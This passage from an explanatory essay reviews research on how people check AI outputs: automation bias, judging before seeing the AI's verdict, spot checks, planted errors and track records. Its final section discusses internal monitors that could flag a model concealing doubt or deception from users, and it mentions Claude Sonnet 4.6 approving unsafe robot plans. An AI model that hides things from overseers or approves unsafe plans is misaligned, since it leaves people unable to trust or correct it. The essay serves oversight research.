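People can check an AI's judgement more independently if they record their own before seeing it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 percent when the suggestion was correct to 19.8 percent when it was wrong, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

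The order in which people see information affects how much a misleading figure skews their estimates. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) describes an experiment in which people estimated quantities after seeing such a figure, or "anchor". Their estimates lay 51 percent of the way from the anchor to the truth when they saw the anchor before the background information, and 68 percent when they saw it afterwards. A confident AI verdict probably works in a similar way, though the anchors in this experiment weren't AI advice.

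Having people judge a case before they see the AI's answer reduces the AI's influence but doesn't remove it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own estimates, saw the AI's, and then made final estimates. They put only slightly more weight on their own first estimate than on the AI's. Even so, an organisation that keeps the first judgements can later check how often people abandoned a right answer after seeing the AI's. It can also measure how far human and AI errors overlap, which it can't do if it records only the final decisions.

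The drawback is that people also hold on to their own mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, reduced the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42 percent, after controlling for whether either answer was right.

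Experts can be especially hard to persuade. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested an AI that correctly identified every severe case of this heart valve narrowing. Working alone, the cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6 percent of severe cases in a deliberately difficult set. With the AI's help, they reported faster and agreed with one another more, but their reports changed little, particularly those of the most experienced.

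Judging first also takes time. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to reach her own verdict and two to compare it with the AI's, she spends twelve minutes on every case and the AI saves her no time. Asking for her own verdict on a random tenth of cases would cut the average to three minutes. On the other cases, she could see the AI's evidence without its verdict, which Jain and colleagues found reduced over-reliance.

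### Finding errors sooner

Organisations can't rely on reviewers to know when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that were easy to overlook. Participants were often highly confident when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks, which couldn't have exposed the defects, and others saw evidence of them but misread it.

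Spot checks give an organisation its own evidence of how often reviewers accept wrong outputs. An expert works out the right answer for each of a random sample of accepted outputs, taking as long as she needs. This requires a lot of expert time when errors are rare. If 2 percent of accepted outputs are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain no errors about 13 percent of the time, and she would have to check about 150 to be 95 percent sure of finding at least one.

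She would find more errors by choosing suspicious cases. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people meant to oversee an AI that graded student tests first regraded everything themselves, but soon found this hopeless and proposed looking at unusual answers and at tests with zero or full marks. But only the random sample lets her estimate how many errors remain among the ordinary-looking cases.

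Planted errors provide immediate feedback, because whoever planted them knows where they are. Suppose a reviewer catches 24 of 60 planted errors, or 40 percent, and 20 real ones. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, there were about 50 real errors and she missed 30. If the planted errors are easier to spot, she missed more than that. People tend to invent errors that people would make, and an AI's own errors may be stranger. Planting an AI's past mistakes is more realistic, but these include only mistakes that somebody eventually found.

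Planted errors would also make it much cheaper to pay people for careful work. In the earlier example, a check took effort worth $1 and caught 80 percent of errors. With one real error in 1,000 outputs, the employer had to offer a bonus of $1,250 for each correct output. If she instead plants an error in 5 percent of outputs and pays $25 for each one the reviewer finds, checking earns the reviewer an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $25 = $1 per output, just enough to cover the effort. The employer would have to deduct something for false alarms, or the reviewer could object to everything. She would also have to keep planted errors out of finished contracts and patients' records.

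When the real outcome is years away, an organisation can ask for forecasts that it can test sooner. A business plan that should pay off in ten years can include predicted sales for the first six months. If those predictions are badly wrong, the company has an early reason to doubt the plan, though accurate ones wouldn't show that the rest of the plan is sound.

### Keeping people able to check

Feedback may also make people better checkers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review. A typical experiment lasted one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies had any conditions with such feedback.

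Human-AI pairs did better than the better partner alone, by 0.30 on the review's scale, when people received both explanations from the AI and feedback on the outcomes. When people received explanations but no feedback, the pairs did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.31. This makes sense if people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations to believe. But the 0.30 gain could be due to chance, and no study had assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the experiments may explain why the results differ.

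In three studies with data on individual trials, people learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals to learn from. This improves joint performance but doesn't necessarily teach people to notice when the AI is wrong. Training for people who check an AI's work should therefore include cases where the AI fails and measure how many of those failures they catch.

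Long experience seems to give people some protection against AI errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine doctors on scans where an AI had wrongly marked a bulge in a brain artery. Inexperienced doctors rated 63 percent of these scans as unremarkable without the AI but only 23 percent with it, while very experienced doctors rated 63 percent as unremarkable both times. However, each group provided only 30 readings per condition. In the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists lost much of their accuracy. Experience also takes years to build, and people need continued practice to keep it.

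Labelled hard cases are scarce, and training people competes with training AI for them. Each case can also test a person only once, because after a reviewer has learned the answer, her next response reflects her memory rather than her detection skill.

### Relying on a track record

People often accept conclusions they can't check because the source has usually been right. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) applies this idea to AI using reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. On this account, a patient can be justified in accepting a diagnosis from a doctor who used AI, even if the patient can't follow the reasoning, as long as this way of working is reliable for that kind of diagnosis.

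A history of complementarity is evidence of such reliability, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. A doctor can't improve on an AI that never errs, and a poor doctor and a poor AI may do better together than apart while still being wrong most of the time. Ferrario and colleagues therefore also look for evidence that the method suits the task, that users are suitably trained, and that someone monitors performance and manages updates. Gathering this evidence takes time and money, and they warn that a gain in accuracy may not be worth having if it depends on constant monitoring by the user.

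This argument gives people a reasonable basis for using work they can't check case by case. But somebody has to know the right answers to build the track record. After 300 correct outputs in a row, a user can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate on similar cases is below 1 percent. The record is weak evidence about different cases, and it may no longer apply after an update to the model. Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know little about how well complementarity holds up under such changes.

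An organisation could test whether an AI's record on easier tasks predicts its accuracy on harder ones before relying on that record. Suppose an AI makes errors in 2 percent of short contracts and 4 percent of medium-length ones, and a firm predicts 8 percent for very long ones. The firm could pay lawyers to fully check 50 very long contracts. If they found errors in 15, the rate would be 30 percent, far above the prediction, and the firm would know not to extrapolate to even longer contracts. Reviewers' detection rates need the same test, because they may fall faster than the AI's accuracy. Even a successful test can't show whether the record holds for tasks that nobody can verify, however much the firm spends.

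### Reading a model's internal activity

The other remedies rely on what an AI writes or on what happens later. Developers can also examine the numerical activity inside a model while it works. If that activity shows that the model is treating a claim as doubtful or hiding something from its user, a reviewer gets a warning that may not appear in the output.

Outside reviewers usually can't monitor a model's internals because they lack access to them. Developers also need examples of known deception or error to measure how often an internal monitor misses something or raises a false alarm. Internal monitors seem better suited to catching concealment than honest mistakes. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 was as sure about the unsafe robot plans as its unanimous approvals suggest, a monitor that looked for hidden doubt would have found none.
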